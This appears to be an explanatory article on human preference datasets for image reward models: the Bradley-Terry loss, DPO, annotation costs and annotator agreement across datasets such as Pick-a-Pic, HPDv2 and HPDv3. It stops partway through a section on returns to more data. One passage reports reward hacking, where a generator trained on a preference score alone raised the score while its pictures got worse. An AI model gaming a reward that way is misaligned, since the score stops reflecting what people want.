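# Human preference datasets for image and video reward models: what they cost and why they transfer poorly between generators

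## How human choices between images become a reward score

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a finished picture and returns a number meant to predict how well people would like that picture as an answer to the prompt. Developers use the number to pick the best of several pictures and to train generators further. Reward models learn from human choices, usually a very large number of them. For each choice, someone looked at two pictures made from the same prompt and said which was better.

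### Why a generator's first training misses what people like

A generator first learns from existing pictures and their captions. Training software mixes noise into a picture, the network predicts the noise (or, in the newer flow-matching variant, the direction of travel between noise and picture), and each update reduces the squared error of that prediction. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter generator trained this way on about 800 million captioned pictures. This training measures error only on existing pictures, not on the generator's own output, so it doesn't account for whether people would like that output.

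The training objective approximates likelihood, so a model scores better when it makes the training pictures more probable. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that most users care about something else, such as how good a picture looks, and that following likelihood more strictly often makes the pictures worse. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the training pictures are also noisy and differ from what users ask for, which leads to wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs, styles that few people like, and harmful content.

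The Lens team filtered out watermarked, blurred and low-scoring pictures before training, but still found uneven aesthetic quality and visible artifacts in the generator's images. Like most developers, they added post-training, which means training a finished generator further to raise a reward or fit preferences.

### From a comparison to a score

The raw data are comparisons, each made up of one prompt, two outputs, and a label marking the preferred output. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one and asked again. Xu and colleagues instead had paid annotators rank between four and nine pictures for each prompt. A ranking of *k* pictures without ties gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine pictures yield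 36.

A pile of such choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality *r*, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their qualities:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

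The sigmoid turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large gap gives near certainty. In a reward model, a neural network supplies r from the prompt and the picture. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(preferred output beats the other).

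Suppose a reward model gives picture A a score of 1.2 and picture B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means that the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to people preferring A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The update raises the chosen picture's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. That probability is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 0.69 if the annotator chose B, so the wrong prediction leads to an update more than twice as strong. If a hundred people judge the same pair and 69 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, so a well-fitted model gives similar scores to pictures that people disagree about.

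Adding the same constant to both images' scores doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, and the loss doesn't guarantee that a portrait and a landscape that both score 1.2 are equally good.

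The model also assumes that each output's quality is independent of the picture beside it. This assumption lets developers train on pairs and then score pictures one at a time, a common practice that *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, count single-picture scores as a practical advantage because developers can use them to filter pictures without a reference picture. Such filtering works if the network learns a consistent zero point across prompts, but comparisons within a prompt do not guarantee that it will.

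Some reward models are trained slightly differently. Kirstain and colleagues kept tied pairs and trained toward a probability of 0.5 for each picture. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had their network output a mean and a spread instead of a single score, and averaged the preference probability over both pictures' spreads to limit the harm from unreliable labels. Compared with the ordinary loss, this raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test set and by less than one percentage point on three other test sets.

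### The parts of a reward model

A reward model usually has two parts. The backbone is a pretrained network that already relates pictures to text, and a small score head added to it turns its output into one number. In the simplest case, the backbone converts the prompt and picture into a list of numbers h. The head then multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the products, and adds a constant b, which gives the score r = wᵀh + b.

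The first widely used reward models, from 2023, used CLIP and BLIP as backbones, which are networks trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP encodes the prompt and the picture separately, as two lists of numbers. PickScore, from Kirstain and colleagues, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products, and scales the sum, so it needs no extra layers to compute the score. Fine-tuning it took less than an hour on eight A100 processors, which was trivial compared with the effort of gathering the choices. ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues, uses BLIP to incorporate the picture's features into the text features, then computes the score with a small network. It overfitted quickly, and worked best when Xu and colleagues froze 70% of the backbone's layers.

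Newer reward models build on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images or video as input. Ma and colleagues chose Qwen2-VL, arguing that CLIP and BLIP extract too little from a picture and its prompt together. These backbones have kept growing. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a single linear head to a VLM with 27 billion parameters and trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between competing models' outputs without knowing which model made which. The head and the Bradley–Terry loss have otherwise changed little since 2023.

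The backbone can also be an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (2026) adds a score head to a pretrained image generator and trains it with the same loss. If this reward model and the generator being trained use the same compressed image format, the reward model can score outputs before they are decoded into pixels, which saves computation.

### Measuring whether the score is right

The standard test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of comparisons held back from training in which the model scores the human-preferred output higher. Random guessing gives 50%. On 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts, ImageReward reached 65.14% and an unmodified CLIP score reached 54.82%.

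An accuracy of 65% is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. On a separate set of 778 image pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same picture 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. A reward model that predicts one person's choice cannot come near 100% accuracy when people disagree this often.

Accuracy figures from different test sets are also hard to compare, because random guessing does not always score 50%. Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties, and gave half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, declared one. Under that rule, random guessing scores 56.8%, human experts 68.0% and PickScore 70.5%. Ma and colleagues list the 70.5% in a table beside results on ImageReward's test set, where random guessing scores 50%, so a reader who compares the columns will overrate PickScore's result.

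The measure also gives the same credit for a correct ordering whether the two scores differ slightly or greatly, and it covers only the outputs in the test set. A developer training a generator needs sensible scores for that generator's pictures, including pictures it does not produce yet.

### Three uses of the score

In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N pictures for one prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the generator unchanged. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt. Human raters preferred the picture PickScore scored highest to an ordinary single picture 71.4% of the time, and to the picture an unmodified CLIP model scored highest 71.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues observe that making N pictures for every one a user sees takes a lot of computation,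 so they trained the generator instead.

**Reinforcement learning.** Here the generator produces pictures, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Black and colleagues showed how to fit diffusion into this scheme: they treat each denoising step as a decision and hand out the reward after the last one. The usual objective is

maximize: average reward − β × (distance from the original generator),

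where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily it counts. Rafailov and colleagues explain why the penalty matters: it keeps the model from drifting far from the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. They were writing about language models, but the reasoning carries over to pictures unchanged.

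Training a generator takes too many scores for people to assign them by hand. In each step of training FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in all. They compared each picture's reward with the average for its prompt, and the update favored pictures above that average. Subtracting the average also removes any constant specific to the prompt, so it doesn't matter that the preference score has no fixed zero point. The reward combined the preference score with automatic checks that the picture followed the prompt. Averaging the weights from two such training runs produced a generator that scored 1,202 points on Arena's leaderboard, compared with 1,133 for the original. On the Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. When the preference score was the only reward, it kept climbing while the pictures stopped improving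 and then got worse, a failure known as reward hacking.

**Building pairs for direct preference optimization.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator directly on comparisons. A reward model can label these comparisons in place of a person, and the results are called synthetic labels. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) produced images with several generators and ranked them using the combined outputs of five existing scoring models.

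DPO does not need a reward model at all, however, and the reason follows from the two formulas above. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement learning objective, whose best solution has a known form. A generator that solves it multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the generator:

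r = β log(p_new / p_original) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

In the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two outputs for the same prompt counts, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the generator's own probabilities take the place of the scores:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(p_new(W) / p_original(W)) − β log(p_new(L) / p_original(L))),

where W is the preferred output and L the other one. Minimizing it makes the preferred output more likely, relative to the original generator, and the rejected one less likely.

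It isn't feasible to compute the probability that a diffusion generator assigns to a finished picture. Karthik and colleagues describe the accepted workaround, which is to add noise to both pictures, measure how well the generator removes it compared with a frozen copy of itself, and use that difference in place of the probability ratio. Training makes the generator better at denoising the preferred picture and worse at denoising the rejected one.

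Large developers also run DPO directly on human labels, which removes the stage of training a reward model. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators looked at several pictures made from the same prompt with different random seeds and marked the best and the worst. In *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators graded six pictures per prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers dropped the 3s and paired the 4s and 5s with the 1s and 2s. This approach doesn't reduce the labeling, since people still have to judge which pictures are better. It also loses the ability to score new pictures indefinitely, because a fixed set of DPO pairs covers only pictures that people have already seen.

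Collecting enough human comparisons to train a good reward model, or to run DPO without one, takes a lot of money and labor. A reward model trained on these comparisons also tends to be less accurate on outputs unlike its training data, a problem called the domain gap, so the labels can go out of date as generators improve.

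## How the image datasets were collected and what they cost

Developers usually either hire annotators to compare images made for the purpose or record the choices people make while using an image generator. Some research groups have done both. Each judgment from a hired annotator costs money, while recorded choices are nearly free but require a product with many users. Between 2023 and 2026, the size of the largest dataset grew from about 25,000 choices to about 5 million.

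### The datasets of 2023 and 2024

The first large dataset cost almost nothing to label. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the history of a channel on the chat platform Discord, where people used a bot to run the open generator Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, the bot returned several pictures, and the user sent one back for refinement. These messages followed a fixed pattern, so a script could recover the prompt, the pictures and the choice. The Human Preference Dataset, or HPD v1, holds 25,205 choices by 2,659 users over 98,807 pictures. Most users chose one picture out of four, which counts as three comparisons because the chosen picture beat each of the others. Counted that way, HPD v1 contains 73,602 comparisons.

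Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a company to build ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward. They took the prompts and pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion output. Applicants took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. An annotator sorted each prompt into a category, flagged problems, rated every picture on three seven-point scales, and then ranked the pictures by dragging them into five slots. An inspector double-checked each annotation. The annotators produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts in two months, or about 15 per prompt.

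Pick-a-Pic also relied on users, but Kirstain and colleagues built the product themselves. They advertised their web app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and people used it to make pictures for free. By the time they wrote their paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. Their experiments used an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a modified Stable Diffusion. To limit careless data, the researchers required a Gmail or Discord login and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, though they raised the cap from time to time. They also banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

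These three datasets covered little besides Stable Diffusion and its relatives. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced HPDv2 to cover a wider range of generators. Its training set contains ordinary photographs and images from DALL·E 2, CogView2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Images from five more generators appear only in the test set, so researchers can check a reward model on unfamiliar output. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and many combine contradictory styles, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences.

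Human Preference Score v2 used 50 labelers and seven quality checkers. Each applicant ranked 300 groups of pictures as a trial, and 61% were hired. In the training set, each of 107,515 groups of four pictures was ranked by one person, which makes 645,090 pairwise comparisons. In the test set, each of 400 larger groups was ranked by ten people, which adds 153,000 and brings the total to 798,090. The paper's datasheet gives 789,090, evidently a misprint with two digits swapped.

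A year later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected more detail about each pair. They worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and about 35% of their pictures came from its generator, Kolors. Their dataset, MHP, has 918,315 pairs. Three annotators scored both pictures in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall quality. That comes to about 22 million scores from 170 annotators. Another 28 people checked a fifth of the work and sent back annotations that differed greatly from their own.

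### HPDv3 and the Arena votes

The datasets above are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced most of the generators in them. Ma and colleagues released HPDv3 in 2025, with 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million pictures. They kept the HPDv2 prompts and made new pictures for them with generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also selected 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet, had a vision-language model describe them, and generated pictures from the descriptions for comparison. They included the photographs to give the reward model examples of very good pictures.

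HPDv3 has the strictest labeling procedure of the seven datasets. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, reaching what Ma and colleagues call an 80% convergence rate. Each applicant then judged 20 random pairs from that set and had to answer at least 16 correctly. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with label confidence above 95%. This filter makes the labels more consistent, but it discards pairs on which people disagree, along with the work of judging them.

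The third part of HPDv3 needed no annotators. Midjourney, a commercial generator, gives its users on Discord four pictures for each prompt, and they pick the one they like. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 of these pictures with the users' choices, much as in HPD v1, and used 150,000 pairs from this source in training their reward model, HPSv3. Each choice came from one person. The choices were only between Midjourney pictures, so they don't show how Midjourney's pictures compare with another generator's.

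Arena's votes do compare different generators. Ban and colleagues used about 5 million votes on the output of more than 100 generators. Visitors to the leaderboard cast these votes between April 16, 2025 and June 7, 2026, at a rate of about 12,000 usable votes a day. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training the reward model.

They filtered prompts more strictly for training the generator itself. A language model rejected prompts that were too short, depended on an existing picture or an obscure name, or were not in fluent English. A generator trained on 10,000 filtered prompts had a win rate 3.6 percentage points higher than one trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts.

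Access to these votes is limited. Everyone who wrote the paper is affiliated with Arena Intelligence, the company behind the leaderboard. The release they announce contains 1,000 training prompts. Other groups can use these with the public PickScore model to repeat the generator training, but they can't train a reward model on the votes. HPDv3 is open to researchers, though its license forbids commercial use. Pick-a-Pic is also public, and HPDv2 has a permissive license.

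| Dataset | Comparisons | Images | Source generators | Who chose | Judges per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (2023) | 25,205 choices, mostly one of four | 98,807 | Stable Diffusion | 2,659 Discord users | 1 |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 | About 50,000 | Stable Diffusion | Hired annotators | 1, plus an inspector |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747, later about 960,000 | About 638,000, later 1,025,015 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Users of a free web app | 1 |
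| HPDv2 (2023) | 798,090 | 433,760 | 4 in training and 9 in testing, plus photographs | 57 contractors | 1 in training, 10 in testing |
| MHP (2024) | 918,315 | 607,541 | 9, including Kolors and Stable Diffusion XL | 198 crowd workers, including inspectors | 3 |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | 1.08 million | 16, including FLUX.1-dev and Midjourney, plus photographs | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 9–19, or 1 for Midjourney |
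| Arena votes (2025–2026) | About 5 million | Two per vote | More than 100 | Visitors to the leaderboard | 1 |

Comparison counts are a poor measure of the human work behind each dataset. In HPDv2, one person ranking four images once counts as six comparisons. In MHP, a pair counts once even though three people judged it, and in HPDv3 up to 19 people may have judged a single comparison. HPDv3 has less than 1.5 times as many comparisons as HPDv2, but it took many times more individual judgments.

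### Hired annotators and people choosing for themselves

Kirstain and colleagues argue that users give better labels because they know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, while a hired annotator knows only what the prompt says. HPD v1 gives an idea of how much this matters. Wu and colleagues had people guess which picture the original user had picked, and the guesses were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. Some of the missing accuracy reflects personal taste and some reflects intentions that the prompt did not express, but the test can't separate the two.

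Hired annotators also follow instructions, so their labels partly record the researchers' priorities. Xu and colleagues told annotators that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. The HPDv2 guidelines ranked an attractive, undistorted picture above a blurry or distorted one that followed the prompt more closely. A reward model trained on such labels will tend to reproduce those priorities, which may not suit a user who needs, for example, two boats in the picture.

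In the HPDv2 paper, Wu and colleagues argue that collecting choices from anonymous users makes it hard to control quality and study bias. They found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic recur more than 50 times and account for 34.9% of the examples. A few persistent users can therefore supply much of the data. Kirstain and colleagues reduced this effect by giving examples from frequent prompts less weight in training.

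The clearest advantage of paying annotators is control over which pairs they judge. A developer can order judgments on a generator that the public has never used, spread them evenly over subjects, and have several people judge the same pair. With one vote per pair, nobody can tell whether a surprising label is a mistake or reflects unusual taste. Arena makes up for this by collecting many votes, which is possible only because its visitors vote for free.

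### What a judgment costs

Karthik and colleagues put a price on the second version of Pick-a-Pic:

959,000 comparisons × $0.05 = $47,950.

Pick-a-Pic's users were unpaid volunteers who came through social media, so nobody paid the "nearly $50K" that the paper gives as the dataset's cost. The exact figure, $47,950, is an estimate of what a developer without such an audience would pay hired annotators to make the same number of choices, once each. The paper took its rate of five cents per choice from guidelines that Otani and colleagues published in 2023 for human evaluation of generated images. The real expenses were building the app and generating the pictures, and Stability AI and Google contributed computing resources.

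Published pay rates suggest that the price of a judgment varies widely. Xu and colleagues state only that they paid "legal market prices". Wu and colleagues list hourly wages of 20 yuan (a little under $3 at the time) for labelers and 25 yuan for checkers in a checklist attached to the HPDv2 paper, but they write in their datasheet that the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay.

At those wages, the 57 HPDv2 contractors would have earned about 544,000 yuan ($78,000), or about ten cents per comparison, if they had all worked 40 hours a week throughout the collection period, March 15 to June 3, 2023. The actual labor cost was probably well below that, because 22 of them worked part-time.

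Judging speed gives another estimate of the cost per judgment. Ma and colleagues report that annotators took an average of 5.74 and 9.56 seconds on two example pairs from HPDv3. At those speeds, a worker earning five cents per judgment would make between $19 and $31 an hour without breaks, while a worker on the HPDv2 wage would cost about half a cent to three quarters of a cent per judgment. Two pairs are a very small sample, and the calculation leaves out training, pauses, inspectors and the annotation company's margin. Still, it suggests that wages alone can change the price by a factor of ten, so five cents is best treated as a reasonable middle figure from 2023.

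Using several judges multiplies the bill directly:

cost = pairs × judges per pair × price per judgment.

The table below applies this formula at five cents and at half a cent. For HPDv3, it includes only the roughly 652,000 training pairs from the new annotation procedure. For MHP, it counts an annotator's four scores on a pair as one judgment, so the estimate is probably too low. All of these figures are estimates, not reported payments.

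| Dataset | Judgments | At 5 cents | At half a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2, one judge | 959,000 | $47,950 | $4,795 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, if three people had judged each pair | 2.88 million | $143,850 | $14,385 |
| MHP, three judges | 2.75 million | $138,000 | $13,800 |
| HPDv3, nine judges for every pair | 5.87 million | $293,000 | $29,300 |
| HPDv3, 19 judges for every pair | 12.39 million | $619,000 | $61,900 |
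| Arena votes, one judge | 5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

Discarded pairs raise the cost further. If nine people judge each pair at five cents per judgment, a pair costs 45 cents. If half the pairs then fail the confidence filter, each usable comparison costs 90 cents, 18 times the price that Karthik and colleagues assumed. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between many uncertain labels and far fewer reliable ones.

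### Why the bill comes back

As generators improve, faults such as mangled hands become rarer, and people start choosing between images based on finer details that comparisons of older images didn't test. Image size also changes. Karthik and colleagues note that Pick-a-Pic's images are 512 pixels on each side, while most recent generators in 2024 already produced images with 1,024.

HPDv2 shows how quickly preference datasets become outdated. The newest version of Stable Diffusion it covers is 2.0. In their datasheet, Wu and colleagues promised an update if their reward model stopped matching human preferences for new generators. Two years later, Ma and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, described HPDv2's coverage as outdated and collected HPDv3. By 2026, Ban and colleagues were post-training FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, neither of which is in HPDv3.

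Generating new pictures is only a small part of the cost of updating a preference dataset. Karthik and colleagues estimate that they spent $185.60 generating 232,000 pictures for their synthetic dataset, or less than a tenth of a cent each, out of a total of about $200. At that rate, the million pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 would cost about $820, compared with $47,950 for the labels. Larger generators cost more to run, but most of the money would still go to paying people to label the pictures.

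Old labels keep some value. HPDv3 includes 327,763 pictures from HPDv2, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 partly on 250,000 filtered HPDv2 comparisons. Three years after PickScore's release, Ban and colleagues tried it in place of their own reward model. Combined with their automatic checks on the pictures, it still produced a version of FLUX.2-dev that a VLM judge preferred to the original 63% of the time. So developers can reuse older labels, though someone still has to pay for judgments on the newest generators.

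### Labels beside computing

Pick-a-Pic's labels, at an estimated $47,950, look expensive next to a single post-training run. Karthik and colleagues report that their method post-trained Stable Diffusion XL in about six days on one A100 GPU. Earlier methods that trained a generator directly against a reward took 64 to 95 A100-days, even with a smaller generator. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, six days cost $288 and 95 days cost $4,560. The estimate for the labels is more than ten times the higher figure.

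Labels would very likely cost more than training in larger runs too. Ban and colleagues used 32 processors to post-train FLUX.2-dev. At five cents each, 5 million votes would cost $250,000, enough to rent those processors for more than five months at $2 an hour each. Their run had 150 updates, so the money would pay for over a day of computing per update, probably far more than needed for the 1,152 fairly small images each update used. Newer processors may cost several times more per hour, but the labels would very likely still cost more than the run.

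However, a developer can spread the cost of labels over many training runs. Ban and colleagues used one reward model to train several versions of FLUX.2-dev and then reused it for Ideogram 4. A large company that trains generators continually can probably afford $50,000 or even $250,000 every year or two. That would be by far the largest expense for a university group that can post-train a generator for a few hundred dollars, which explains why such groups depend on public datasets even when the images come from old generators.

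## Why so many comparisons are used

Developers collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons partly because each one gives little information. People also disagree about which picture is better, and a reward model must handle many kinds of prompt, style and fault. Most of the benefit may come from the first 100,000 or so comparisons, although the evidence for that is limited.

### One bit at most

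A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides one bit of information if both are equally likely and less if one is more likely. It doesn't record how much better the chosen picture was or why the annotator chose it. Someone who picks one portrait over another may have noticed a sixth finger in the rejected one, or may just like warm colors.

Counting a ranking as separate comparisons overstates how much information it holds. Four pictures can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, but datasets count it as six comparisons. These comparisons overlap because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. At 4.6 bits for every six comparisons, the 645,090 training comparisons in HPDv2 hold fewer than 500,000 bits. A ranking of nine pictures counts as 36 comparisons and carries at most 18.5 bits.

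### How often people agree

Disagreement reduces the information further. Published agreement figures range from about 60% to 85%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Data | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, 778 pairs | Two annotators choose the same picture | 65.3% |
| ImageReward, 778 pairs | Two researchers choose the same picture | 71.2% |
| HPDv2 test set | Two annotators choose the same picture | 78.1% |
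| HPDv2 test set | One annotator agrees with the averaged ranking | 85.0% |
| HPDv2 | "Convergence" | 59.9% |
| HPDv3 | "Convergence" | 76.5% |

Xu and colleagues drew the ImageReward pairs from 40 prompts. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each group of test pictures and then compared the rankings pair by pair.

Ma and colleagues report convergence of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for HPDv3. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators on pairs with the same prompt but give no formula. It can't be the rate at which two people agree, because that rate was 78.1% on HPDv2's test set, and agreement can't be measured on its training set, where only one person ranked each group. The higher figure for HPDv3 suggests that its labels are more consistent, but neither figure can be compared with ImageReward's 65.3%.

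Agreement also depends heavily on which pictures people compare. In HPDv2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second figure almost matches the agreement rate in ImageReward, where all the pictures come from Stable Diffusion. Today's leading generators are probably closer to each other in quality than GLIDE was to Stable Diffusion, so new comparisons are likely to be the harder kind.

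### What a vote adds

Suppose that for every pair there is a majority view, meaning the picture most people would choose if everyone were asked, and that each annotator matches it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both match the majority or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If agreement is 65%, *p* is about 0.77, so a single label matches the majority view 77% of the time. With three annotators, the winner of the vote matches it if at least two of them do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 87%. With nine annotators, the probability is 97%.

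HPDv2 allows a rough check of this model. Its annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, which implies that one person should match the majority 87% of the time. The measured agreement with the averaged ranking was 85.0%. ImageReward's figures fit the model badly. Xu and colleagues report that one annotator agreed with the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than with another individual. That can't happen under this model, so they probably counted ties differently in the two cases.

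The weakest assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. If opinion were almost evenly split on half the pairs, and each annotator matched the majority 89% of the time on the rest, overall agreement would still be about 65%. But a single label would then match the majority on 69% of pairs and a vote of nine on only about 75%, because nine votes can't reliably identify a very slim majority. The assumption that annotators judge independently can also fail. If they share a habit, such as always choosing the brighter picture, more votes from the same pool will repeat the mistake.

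### More judges or more pairs

A developer who can pay for 9,000 judgments could label 9,000 pairs once each or 1,000 pairs nine times each. The table uses the simple model above and assumes that all pairs are equally hard. The last column multiplies the number of pairs by the information each pair's label gives about the majority view. That information is 1 bit if the label is always right and 0 bits if it is no better than a coin toss.

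| Judges per pair | Pairs | Label matches majority | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 77% | About 2,100 bits |
| 3 | 3,000 | 87% | About 1,300 bits |
| 9 | 1,000 | 97% | About 800 bits |

Labeling more pairs gives more than twice as much information and covers nine times as many pictures. Generating the extra pictures costs little compared with the labels. Wrong labels do limited harm if they are random, because a reward model fits one scoring rule to all the pairs and the errors partly cancel. HPSv2, the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on HPDv2, learned from groups that only one person had ranked. It still predicted the test labels 83.3% of the time, more often than one annotator agreed with another.

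Each comparison in a test set needs more judges than one in a training set. Under the same assumptions, a reward model that always predicted the majority preference would match only 77% of labels from single judges, and a developer could mistake the noise in the labels for a fault in the model. The same model would match 97% of labels decided by a vote of nine judges. HPDv2 uses more judges per comparison in its test set for this reason.

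HPDv3 has many judges for its training pairs as well. The confidence score that Ma and colleagues used to filter the pairs isn't simply the share of votes, since one of their examples has a score of 0.98 although only eight of nine annotators agreed. Their reward model beat earlier ones on most test sets, but HPDv3 also includes images from newer generators and their model has a larger backbone, so the result doesn't show that the extra judges were worth paying for.

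### Errors and differences of taste

The calculation treats every minority vote as a mistake, but some people do prefer the other picture. In principle, showing the same person the same pair twice would help distinguish mistakes from real differences in taste, since someone who switches answers has made an error or has no firm preference.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) instead collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each picture on a sliding scale. They then trained a model to predict each person's ratings from the picture, the prompt, the person's demographic details and some of their earlier ratings.

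The most informative test used pairs of pictures that people ranked in opposite orders. An ordinary reward model gives each picture one score for everybody, so when two people disagree, it is right about one and wrong about the other, and its accuracy is 50%. The personalized model reached 61.4% for people whose ratings were in its training data and 55.2% for new people. Random error would be unpredictable, so at least some of the disagreement is stable taste. How much is unclear, because a better model might predict more of it.

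Near-ties account for much of the remaining error. When Maerten and colleagues dropped pairs to which a person had given similar ratings, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. On all pairs from new people, it was 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the individual. Personalization therefore added only two percentage points, and most of HPSv3's errors must have other causes.

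More judges per pair reduce error, but they can't reconcile different tastes. If a third of people love a picture, it will usually lose a vote of nine judges. The result also depends on who votes. About 89% of HPDv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and Maerten and colleagues found that optimizing pictures for their younger participants produced more saturated colors. A developer who wants to serve different tastes needs many labels from each person, or at least from each kind of person, which increases the number of comparisons.

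### Prompts, styles and faults

A reward model must also learn what people object to, and pictures can go wrong in many ways. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open generators. They judged each pair overall and on six points: aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were there. The overall choice correlated strongly with every point except the presence of requested objects. Several points were only weakly related to one another, so a reward model that has learned to spot bad anatomy won't necessarily recognize the wrong style.

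Some faults rarely come up. Raters often marked style and artifacts as not relevant, because the prompt named no style or neither picture had visible artifacts. Suppose a fault decides one comparison in 500. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would then have about 20 examples of it, and if 23% of labels are wrong, four or five of those would be mislabeled. A million comparisons would have 2,000 examples, enough to make the pattern clear despite the wrong labels.

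Choosing prompts carefully makes better use of the same number of labels. Xu and colleagues measured how similar prompts were and selected 10,000 varied ones. Ma and colleagues sorted prompts into 12 categories and matched the proportions to those in a large collection of user prompts. They also used at most 50 pictures per prompt, whereas some prompts in the older datasets have more than 100.

More votes won't fix a fault that voters tend to overlook. Ban and colleagues found that their reward model, even with about 5 million votes, was poor at checking whether a picture contained everything the prompt asked for. This fits Parthasarathy and colleagues' finding that the presence of requested objects was only weakly linked to people's overall choice.

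### Measured returns to more data

In an early measurement for ImageReward in 2023, Xu and colleagues trained the same BLIP-based reward model on training sets of four sizes. The sizes appear to be numbers of prompts, with about 15 comparisons per prompt.

| Training set | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | 63.18% |
| 4,000 | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 65.14% |

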